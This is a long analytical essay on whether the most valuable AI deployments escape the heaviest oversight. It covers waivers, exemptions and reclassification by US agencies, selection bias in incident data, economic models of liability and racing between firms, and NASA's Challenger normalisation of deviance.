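# Why the most valuable AI deployments can escape the heaviest oversight

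## What exactly is the claim, and how could it be tested?

Organisations usually check an AI system before using it. A bank tests a lending model for errors, a government office writes an impact assessment, and a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities. While the checks run, the system's owner loses something, such as sales or a lead over a rival. This cost of delay tends to grow with the system's value. The owners of the most valuable systems therefore have the most reason to seek a shorter test or a lower risk rating, and their systems may be checked less than the risks call for. If that happens, there are two possible remedies. One is pre-commitment, where an organisation binds itself in advance to a course it will later be tempted to abandon. The other is gatekeepers, people or bodies outside the project whose approval or published judgement a deployment needs.

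Two US government systems show where the suspicion comes from. The Department of Labor has an office tool that removes personal details from text. The department classes it as high-impact AI, the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. By April 2026, the department had put in place every safeguard required for such systems, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. In May 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against government records. Eight months later, ICE had not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring plan, and had not set up a fail-safe or a way to appeal, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

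The ICE app would support the claim more clearly if the agency had launched it under a waiver, which is official permission for one system to skip a requirement that applies to it. Nobody has reported one, and the deadline for documenting the safeguards was still some weeks away. One of the few waivers FedScoop found in use covered a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy does not class as high-impact. Anyone can pick a pair of systems that makes the claim look true, or use the Los Alamos tool to make it look false.

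### Value to whom?

Deployment means putting an AI system to real work, whether for customers, for the public or inside the organisation that built it. Different parties can gain different amounts from the same deployment. A program that spots tumours early may be worth a great deal to patients but little to the hospital that pays for it. The claim concerns value to the owner, meaning the person or body that decides when to launch and loses out from any delay, because the owner is the one who may be tempted to launch with less oversight.

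Review is any check that can delay, change or stop a deployment, such as testing, an impact assessment or sign-off. A report that nobody has to read before launch does not count. The owner loses time to review, while much of the benefit goes to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this mismatch as a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is software that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the harm falls on the victims.

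Delaying a system that detects tumours, for example, can also harm the public, so a risk may warrant less than the maximum possible review. The federal test for waivers allows for this. Under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo to agencies from Russell Vought, the White House budget director, an official may waive a safeguard that would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or one that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground protects the people exposed to the system, while the second protects the agency's work and is easier to meet the more the agency values the system.

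Oversight includes review before deployment, and monitoring and accountability afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the work into monitoring a system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. A test before launch covers assessing and deciding, but only once. An owner could therefore launch after a brief test and still watch the system closely, with staff ready to switch it off. Whether that counts as escaping oversight depends on whether someone can catch and reverse the harm, which is possible for a wrong film recommendation but mostly not for a wrongful arrest.

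### Routes of escape

A valuable system can avoid some or all of its review in at least six ways. The examples are invented.

| Route | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exemption | A rule places a whole class of uses outside review | A city exempts emergency services, so its ambulance-dispatch AI needs no assessment |
| Waiver | An official lets one system skip a requirement that applies to it | A tax office drops the appeals process for its fraud detector until the filing season ends |
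| Reclassification | The owner moves a system into a lower risk category, and stricter requirements fall away | An insurer renames its claims-refusal model an "advisory tool" |
| Shortened testing | The review takes place, but in less time or depth | A developer cuts six weeks of safety tests to one because a rival launches on Friday |
| Internal deployment | The developer uses the system only within its own organisation | A lab gives its strongest unreleased model to its own engineers, and rules on product launches never apply |
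| Changing the rule | The organisation rewrites the requirement itself | A company raises the danger threshold in its policy a month before a new model would have crossed it |

The policy in the last example is a safety framework, a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. These frameworks are mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

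The legal paper *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) classifies forms of "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, under the European Union's AI Act. The act places stricter requirements on high-risk systems than on general-purpose models, so a firm selling AI to schools has a reason to present its product as a general-purpose model. A developer near the threshold for the most heavily regulated general-purpose models has a reason to "benchmark shop", choosing tests on which its model does not look too capable. In both cases, the firm faces lighter requirements without making its product safer.

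Real cases often combine routes. ICE reclassified a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025, moving it back to pilot status, which has an exemption (FedScoop, *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, 2026). ICE's parent department later changed the rule as well, issuing a new directive that allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses (Wilkinson, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, 2026).

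The routes leave very different amounts of documentation. A federal waiver comes with a written justification, but an exemption may leave no record because nobody files a form for a system the rule doesn't cover. Internal deployment is the hardest to see from outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a public launch produces user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while internal use produces none of these. Waivers will therefore be over-represented in almost any collection of evidence, even if they are the least important route.

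Not every use of a route is an escape. An office may have put a harmless tool in the wrong category and then corrected the mistake. Agencies also reclassify tools upwards, as Homeland Security did when it moved an airport-screening tool into the high-impact category in the same revision that FedScoop covered.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that valuable AI escapes oversight may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one can be useless for another.

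- **The pressure claim:** valuable uses attract more attempts to avoid review.
- **The shortfall claim:** valuable uses get more review than minor ones, but less than their risk warrants.
- **The inversion claim:** valuable uses get less review than minor ones in absolute terms.

Invented numbers show how far apart these are. The table lists three systems in order of rising value and risk, and the example assumes someone could say how many weeks of review each one warrants.

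| System | Review warranted | Received if reviewers resist all pressure | Received under the shortfall claim | Received under the inversion claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office chatbot | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| CV screener | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Police face-matching app | 40 weeks | 40 weeks | 16 weeks | 1 week |

Under the shortfall claim, the police app gets four times as much review as the chatbot but only 40% of what it needs. A spokesperson could truthfully describe it as the organization's most heavily reviewed system despite that shortfall.

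The pressure claim is about attempts to reduce oversight, so it can hold even where reviewers refuse every request. To test it, one would count requests for waivers, downgrades and shorter tests, and compare the rates for valuable systems and less valuable ones of similar risk. A higher rate among the valuable systems would support the claim, while an equal or lower rate would count against it. Some of these choices go through a formal process. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo from the US Office of Personnel Management, sets out the options for a use that the rules presume to be high-impact: document that the label does not fit, apply the safeguards, or ask for a waiver. But failed attempts rarely become public. Agencies have to publish the waivers they grant, but those records reveal little about the requests they turned down, and informal pressure,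 such as a manager's remark that the launch date cannot move, is not recorded.

Testing the claim that valuable systems get too little review requires a standard for how much review a given risk warrants, and there is no agreed standard. The most usable one is probably the organisation's own rule, if it was written before anyone knew which system it would delay. Another is the amount of review given to equally dangerous systems that earn less. If value is the cause, the shortfall should grow with value among systems of equal risk. Finding a valuable system with too little review is not enough, because the organisation may review everything badly. A shortfall can also arise without pressure from owners, when reviewers lack the staff or skill to examine complicated systems.

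Testing the inversion claim doesn't require an estimate of risk. It is enough to count weeks of testing or completed checks for every system, as long as a quickly completed form isn't treated as equal to a month of outside testing. This makes the claim the easiest version to refute, because a full inventory showing that an organisation's valuable systems got more review would refute it for that organisation. It is also the boldest version, since most rules require more review as the stakes rise. It looks most plausible where an exemption or internal deployment takes a whole class of valuable systems out of review.

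### Why scandals are a poor sample

Collecting AI failures and counting how many of the systems had skipped review can mislead, because it leaves out the systems that didn't fail. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) demonstrated this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, using an example from economics. Scholars had studied five fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five had repressed or co-opted organised labour, and concluded that doing so helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, but the earlier studies had left them out.

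Reported AI failures add a further distortion, because the press pays more attention to some systems than to others. Suppose companies launch 10,000 systems, half of them valuable and half minor, and skip review for one in five of each, so that value has no effect on review. One in ten of the unreviewed systems fails, as does one in fifty of the reviewed ones. Reporters learn of half the failures among valuable systems and one in twenty among minor ones. They would then know of 99 failures, made up of 50 unreviewed valuable systems, 40 reviewed valuable systems, 5 unreviewed minor systems and 4 reviewed minor systems. Among these cases, unreviewed valuable systems would outnumber unreviewed minor ones ten to one, and 56% of the systems would have skipped review, compared with 20% of all systems launched.

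Actual incident records have much the same weakness. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how widely the systems are used, and how often each use causes harm. Before an incident enters a public database, someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The report then has to be picked up and fit the database's definition of an incident. An incident in which a chatbot shocks an American user easily passes these steps, but one in which a credit-scoring model quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably does not. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and a similar collection at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held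 9,218. Much of that gap reflects differences in how the two collections gather news stories and divide them into incidents.

Other researchers who use these databases give similar warnings. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists favour surprising or controversial cases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with company disclosures, warns that the records over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, which are also likely to own many of the most valuable deployments. But failures inside a developer seldom reach a reporter, so the databases can exaggerate the problem among famous products and miss it in internal deployment.

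A single well-documented scandal can still prove that there is a way to avoid oversight and show who created it. To learn how often deployments avoid oversight this way, researchers need a list of deployments compiled before anyone knew which would fail.

### Why value and risk are hard to separate

Even with a complete list, a second difficulty remains, because the things that make a system valuable often make it dangerous as well. A lending model used to assess ten million applicants earns more than one used to assess ten thousand, and its errors can harm more people. Kwon and Casper make the same point about AI used inside the companies that build it, where deep integration and wide permissions make a system both valuable and hard to assess.

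This can mislead in both directions. An analyst who sees that valuable systems get more weeks of testing may reject the claim, even though the extra weeks only partly match the extra risk. Another may find that valuable systems get too little testing for their risk and blame their owners' greed, when the reason is that dangerous systems are harder to test. Comparing systems of equal risk and different value would avoid both errors, if there were a trustworthy measure of risk.

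Official labels are a poor measure of risk because agencies can reclassify systems. In the January 2026 inventory that FedScoop examined, Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. If some of those 46 got their label under pressure from people who wanted the tool quickly, comparing labels with reviews would reveal no problem, because the systems would have received the light review their label requires. A sounder study would have outsiders rate each system's risk without knowing its label or what it earns.

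It may be easier to test the claim by following one system over time. Suppose a developer plans six weeks of tests, a competitor announces a launch, and the developer stops after two. The model and its risk haven't changed, but the developer now stands to lose much more by waiting. Unless the early results had already settled the safety question, the announcement is the most likely reason the developer skipped the other four weeks.

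## Why would pressure to skip review grow with the value of a deployment?

The more valuable a system is, the more its owner loses by waiting for review. But an owner who has to pay for any damage has more reason to want a dangerous system checked. A small model shows when the loss from waiting outweighs that reason.

Suppose a deployment earns a firm v dollars a week and review takes T weeks, so delay costs vT. The review has a probability q of averting a loss L. Most of that loss would fall on other people, who could sue, but the firm can't pay out more than its assets, A. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the firm's earnings represent the whole benefit of the deployment and that courts make the firm pay for all the harm it can afford. Then society gains from the review if qL > vT, while the firm gains if q·min(L, A) > vT, where min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A.

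Value alone doesn't increase the pressure to skip review if the firm can always pay for the damage and its weekly earnings v and potential loss L grow in proportion. In an invented example, a tool earns $0.1m a week and needs a four-week review, which has a 1% chance of averting an $80m loss. The review is worth $0.8m to the firm and costs it four weeks' earnings, or $0.4m. For a system with 500 times the earnings and potential damage, the review would be worth $400m and cost $200m. The review is worth twice its cost in both cases, so the firm has the same reason to go ahead with it.

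### When the firm can't pay for the harm

Now suppose the larger system could do $200bn of damage and the firm has $40bn in assets. Because the system is riskier, its review takes 12 weeks.

| | Small deployment | Large deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly earnings (v) | $0.1m | $50m |
| Length of review (T) | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Cost of delay (vT) | $0.4m | $600m |
| Possible loss (L) | $80m | $200bn |
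| Value of review to society (qL) | $0.8m | $2bn |
| Value of review to the firm (q·min(L, A)) | $0.8m | $400m |

Society has a stronger case for reviewing the large system than the small one, since the benefit of review is more than three times the cost of delay. But review would cost the firm $600m and spare it an expected loss of only $400m, so the firm would rather skip it.

The result depends on both changes. If the review took only four weeks, the delay would cost $200m and the firm would accept it. If the firm could pay the full $200bn, it would accept the 12-week review. Longer review for riskier uses is sensible, but it also gives firms more to gain from avoiding review, especially for the systems that most need it.

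At these figures, the firm would accept eight weeks of delay for either system, while society would accept 40 weeks for the large one. The firm applies the same standard to both systems, but the large one warrants a stricter standard. If the firm has to choose between a full review and none, it gives the small tool a four-week review and skips review of the large system, as in the inversion claim.

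The firm is more likely to review too little if it can stop partway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the risk from an advanced AI system as falling quickly at first, then more slowly, as its developers wait and learn. If review works the same way, the firm will stop once another week adds less than 0.125 percentage points to the chance of averting the loss, while society would want it to continue until a week adds less than 0.025 points.

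Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed the effects of limited assets for accidents in general. A party is judgment proof if it can't pay all the damages a court awards against it. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. An electricity company with $100m might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses and spend too little on running it safely.

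In Shavell's model, parties who must pay for any harm they cause take no care if they are poor enough, and more care as their assets grow. Their incentive depends on the size of the harm compared with their assets, which isn't the same as the value of the deployment. A start-up with $30m would skip the review of even the small tool, because 1% of $30m is less than the $0.4m cost of delay. A company with $200bn would review both systems. The cap on what owners can pay makes the pressure to skip review grow with a deployment's value only if potential harm outgrows the owner's wealth as deployments become more valuable. This seems plausible for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a weapon, but much less so for a profitable system that recommends films.

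A government agency can't go bankrupt the way a company can. But if the officials who choose the launch date bear little of the harm from a wrongful arrest, they will decide as if A were small.

A firm with limited assets may skip a review without making society worse off, because a delay also deprives users of the system's benefits. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, asked when a developer without competitors would choose the launch date that is best for society. They found that it does so when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of users' benefit to its own profit. In the large case, the firm escapes $4 of harm for every $1 it pays. If users gained $200m a week on top of the firm's $50m, the two ratios would be equal, and skipping the 12-week review would be best for society too. The firm's choice to skip it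 hurts society only if users gain less than about $117m a week.

### Who can afford an exemption?

An owner may have to spend money to avoid review, for example on lawyers, lobbyists and expert reports. Suppose this costs $2m, whatever the size of the project. For the large system, an exemption saves $600m in delay costs and gives up $400m of protection, leaving the firm $198m better off after expenses.

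The owner of the small tool has no reason to want an exemption, since the review is worth more than it costs. Even if nobody could sue over the tool, and the review were worth nothing to its owner, the exemption would save $0.4m and cost $2m, so the owner would complain but wait the four weeks. At that price, an exemption from a four-week review can only be worthwhile for systems that earn more than $0.5m a week. This is probably the simplest argument for the inversion claim. Where owners face little liability, all of them would like to avoid review, but only those with large projects find it worth paying for.

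Members of the public could oppose the exemption. If the firm skips the review, they face $1.6bn of expected harm that the firm will never pay for, about eight times what the firm gains. But in a country of 320 million people, that is $5 per person, and few people would spend an evening reading about AI rules to save $5.

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) used this kind of reasoning to explain why industries win favours from governments. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5bn a year at the time, and Stigler thought an informed public vote would have rejected them. But people who each lose a little don't find it worthwhile to learn about a policy and fight it, while the industry will work to replace a politician who refuses it a favour. Stigler also suggested that the cost of obtaining a law, rather than being fixed like the $2m, rises more slowly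 than the size of the industry seeking it, which shuts out the smallest industries.

Stigler expected organised opponents to change the outcome, and found some evidence in the history of occupational licences. Livestock farmers buy much of vets' work and share an interest in keeping fees down, and states with a lot of livestock introduced licences for vets later. By the same logic, a developer should find it harder to win an exemption for software that hospitals buy than for software that police use on strangers in the street.

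This argument has limits. Stigler's best-known claim is that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. ProMarket calls that an exaggeration and lists it first among the essay's weaknesses. Stigler's own figures on oil also don't show the largest firms gaining the most. The smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

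Large firms may also prefer strict rules to exemptions. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's point that established companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe far more easily than small innovators can. A leading AI developer might likewise prefer a costly review for everyone to an exemption for itself, because the review would keep smaller rivals out. So a firm that can afford the fixed cost of seeking an exemption may still not seek one.

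### What a race adds

A firm that waits for review loses the earnings from the weeks of delay. If it is racing competitors, it can also lose its lead, and with it the earnings of later years.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

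A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if that is 1 or more.

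The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas when µ is 2, meaning skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

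More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With the importance of skill (µ) at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

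In this model, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's skill, including their own. Teams that know everyone's skill may find that they are nearly equal, and then the leader cuts precautions to stay ahead. Whether teams are at greater risk when they know everyone's skill or only their own depends on the enmity between them. Knowing everyone's skill can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

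Because the payoffs always run from 0 to 1, a bigger prize matters only if the gap between first and second place grows as a share of it. If the values of both places grow in proportion, the effect cancels out, as it did with v and L. Suppose winning is worth $100bn, coming second is worth $50bn and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Enmity is then 0.5. If the first prize rises to $500bn and second place stays at $50bn, enmity rises to 0.9, and every team has more reason to cut precautions.

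The finding about information has not held up well. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck, so that a better score only improves the odds. In their model, a race is safer when everyone knows everyone's capabilities than when each side knows only its own, unless small leads strongly affect who wins. This is because rivals often learn that they are far apart and compete less. Overestimating a rival can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

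*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for profits, the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A firm's limited assets affect this pressure through the danger to others. A high deployment value, v, could add to the pressure from the contest if most of the earnings go to whoever launches first.

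Other work suggests that raising the stakes does not always produce more racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes more likely as the leading system gets further ahead of that research. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they hold back without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

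The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and they show this restraint because a disaster would destroy everything they have. Firms may therefore be most tempted by middling dangers, which would harm other people a lot but leave the firm in business.

Restraint also requires firms to see what their rivals are doing, so it is harder to sustain if a firm can develop stronger systems internally for a while before anyone notices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the decision only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

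These are results about imaginary firms. They show which conditions would make racing rational, and leave open how often real developers meet them.

### Reasons for a firm to welcome review

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the forces that push firms towards safety. Customers who prefer safe products and can recognise them will pay more for them. An accident damages a firm's reputation, which matters most to firms that expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. Accidents can also bring lawsuits and stricter rules.

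Fairly small effects of this kind could change the firm's decision in the large case. Suppose customers would pay 10% more for a year for a system that has passed a full review. The premium would bring in $260m, which together with the $400m of averted losses exceeds the $600m cost of delay. This incentive to complete the review grows with the value of the deployment, because a 10% premium brings in more money when sales are higher.

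Concern for reputation is a weaker reason to review the deployments with the largest risks. An $80m accident with the small tool might cost the firm another $500m in lost sales of its other products, which would give it a much stronger reason to review that tool. But if an accident has already bankrupted the firm, lost sales can't add to what it loses.

Askell and colleagues doubt that these forces are strong enough for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the developers may not know either. The harm often falls on people who never chose the product, such as defendants whom a court's software wrongly rates as dangerous. They also note that firms may give too little weight to catastrophes if the damages would exceed what they could pay. Drug companies also have a strong incentive to launch early, but Askell and colleagues think they avoid a race to the bottom on safety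 mainly because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

The cost of delay may be smaller than vT, which assumes that sales lost during the delay are never recovered, as when a newer model will replace the system on a fixed date. If the system will instead sell for one year whenever it launches, a 12-week delay postpones the full $2.6bn of revenue, which costs about $60m at 10% interest. The firm would then wait, since the review is worth $400m to it.

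Going first may not be an advantage. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that later entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader's work and learn what customers want. Choi and colleagues describe a case in which firms launch later than would be best for the industry, because each hopes the other will go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. So under the model, the pressure should be strongest where a product will soon be out of date and the first to launch keeps most of the customers, and much weaker where earnings are high but those conditions are absent.

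### Liability, insurance and deadlines

Governments can change three of the terms in the firm's calculation. Liability rules determine how much of L the firm has to pay, compulsory insurance increases A, the amount available to pay it, and review deadlines limit T.

The model already assumes that the firm is liable for all the harm it causes, and that wasn't enough to make it accept review in the large case. Shavell found that a negligence rule works better when assets are limited, because a firm that took proper care owes nothing. Suppose the risk of the $200bn accident is 3% without review and 2% with it. Under strict liability, where the firm pays whether or not it was careful, review saves it 1% of $40bn, or $400m. Under negligence, review removes its whole liability and saves it 3% of $40bn, or $1.2bn, so the firm would accept the 12-week delay.

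A negligence rule works only if a court knows what a proper review would have been, and there is no agreed standard for AI. The rule also leaves victims with nothing if the firm was careful and the accident happened anyway.

Another option is to make parent companies or others connected with the firm liable too, which raises the total victims can claim. Shavell expected this to reduce risk if those parties have assets to lose and enough control over the firm to change its behavior.

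Insurance gives the firm a reason to care about losses larger than it could pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is only $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, and they may decide the activity isn't worthwhile.

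In the large case, the firm would need cover for the $160bn that it can't pay. An insurer that could check whether the review had taken place would charge $1.6bn less if it had. Adding the $400m that the firm already saves, the review would be worth $2bn to the firm, the same as to society. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same premium either way. The firm is then even less careful than before, because paying the premium leaves it with fewer assets to lose.

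Insurance also has practical limits. Askell and colleagues warn that the largest AI harms may be too big for any insurer to cover. Compulsory insurance can also block a worthwhile project if its owner can't afford the premium before the project earns money. The main alternative is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but that also excludes poorer firms whose projects would do more good than harm. Shavell found that the best minimum is lower than the full amount of the harm.

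A deadline instead reduces the cost of delay. If reviewers had to finish within six weeks, the large deployment would lose $300m rather than $600m. Suppose the shorter review has a 0.8% chance of averting the loss instead of 1%. It is then worth $320m to the firm, more than the delay costs, so the firm has a reason to accept it. After subtracting the cost of delay, society gains $1.3bn, slightly less than the $1.4bn from a full review, but it gains nothing if the firm avoids review. The best argument for fast review is that a quicker process that owners of valuable systems accept can do more good than a thorough one they escape.

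The argument fails if the reviewers need the other six weeks. If the chance of averting the loss falls below 0.75%, the firm would again want an exemption. If the system is approved automatically at the deadline, its owner can also avoid scrutiny by handing over the important documents in the last week. More reviewers would help, although whoever pays them may also want a quick answer. A firm could instead promise to wait the full 12 weeks, but it would still face the $600m cost of waiting when the time came.

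A minimum review period for all competitors would deal with the race more directly, because a firm wouldn't lose its place to a rival by waiting. But the rule would have to cover every serious competitor, and Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily.

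## What does research on organisations show about safety review under pressure?

Accident investigators often find that the organisation held every review its rules required, but the reviewers approved something they would have rejected a few years earlier. Nobody had chosen to lower the standard, unlike in a firm that skips a review because the delay would cost too much.

### How NASA got used to a dangerous fault

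On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known since 1981 that hot gas was damaging the seals.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) studied why NASA kept flying the shuttle despite signs of danger. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal something that their own standards once counted as a fault. At NASA, this happened in a cycle. Engineers found a sign of danger, NASA officially acknowledged it, the engineers studied it, a formal review accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. At the next sign of danger, the engineers compared the damage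 with what they had accepted last time and no longer with the original standard.

The boosters' designers had expected no erosion of the seals. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that this standard had loosened considerably.

| Flight | Damage | What engineers concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a seal by 0.053 inches | The protective putty was at fault, and applying it differently would help |
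| February 1984 | Gas eroded a seal by 0.040 inches | Erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a seal with 0.095 inches missing had still worked in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Gas blew past a first seal on the coldest launch so far | The next flight might behave the same way, which was acceptable |
| April 1985 | Gas eroded a first seal by 0.171 inches and reached the second | A weak leak test had missed a bad seal, and a stronger test would catch the next one |

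The April damage, in a nozzle joint, was almost twice the supposed maximum. The engineers had already explained away three warnings, and they explained this one away too.

In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's accidents, Vaughan explains why the warnings didn't alarm people more. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and the latest repair seemed to have worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

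According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had listed the booster joint as "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that it had no backup and that its failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, the manager of the booster project, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the joint, but he then regularly waived it. The commission also found that NASA's system for tracking anomalies held no record of the constraints or the waivers.

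On a call the night before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The Presidential Commission noted with some surprise that nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan wrote that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*), and put more weight on NASA's ordinary standards of proof, which the engineers' patchy data on cold weather couldn't meet.

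The commission's account seems stronger on the night before the launch, when the engineers objected and were overruled, and Vaughan's on the years before that, when the engineers themselves kept recommending flight.

NASA's record of success was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record was almost certain if the managers were right, but it still had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were, so it did little to show whose estimate was better. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

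### Why four levels of review approved it

Before each launch, problems had to go through a four-level Flight Readiness Review, which was open to all and adversarial by design. But the upper levels depended on the project's own engineers for data and analysis. Each level passed its conclusion up to the next, and the review confirmed the decision to fly with damaged seals. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can hide how serious a problem is from the people responsible for oversight, even if nobody conceals anything.

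NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and couldn't run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent, but it inspected only occasionally.

Vaughan also describes a "culture of production", in which keeping to the launch schedule mattered partly because Congress decided NASA's budget every year. NASA stopped flights for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but it wouldn't stop them for a long investigation of a fault the shuttle seemed to tolerate. So schedule pressure may cause most of its harm when the evidence is ambiguous, and an organisation can still cite the launches it halted as proof that it puts safety first.

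After Challenger, the commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created a headquarters office, but safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Budget cuts later reduced their numbers, and a run of successful flights made the cuts look reasonable. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and engineers had come to accept it.

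The official report on Columbia drew detailed parallels with Challenger, but Vaughan was on the investigation's staff, so the report isn't an independent test of Vaughan's theory. The safety offices' source of funding, however, is a matter of record and doesn't depend on any theory of culture.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought something similar would happen in almost any workplace under pressure. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Work beyond the first boundary costs so much that the business fails. Work beyond the second is a heavier load than people will bear. The third separates safe work from unsafe work.

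Managers push work away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers move it away from the second by finding easier methods. Both tend to bring the work closer to the third. People constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and keep the ones that save money or effort.

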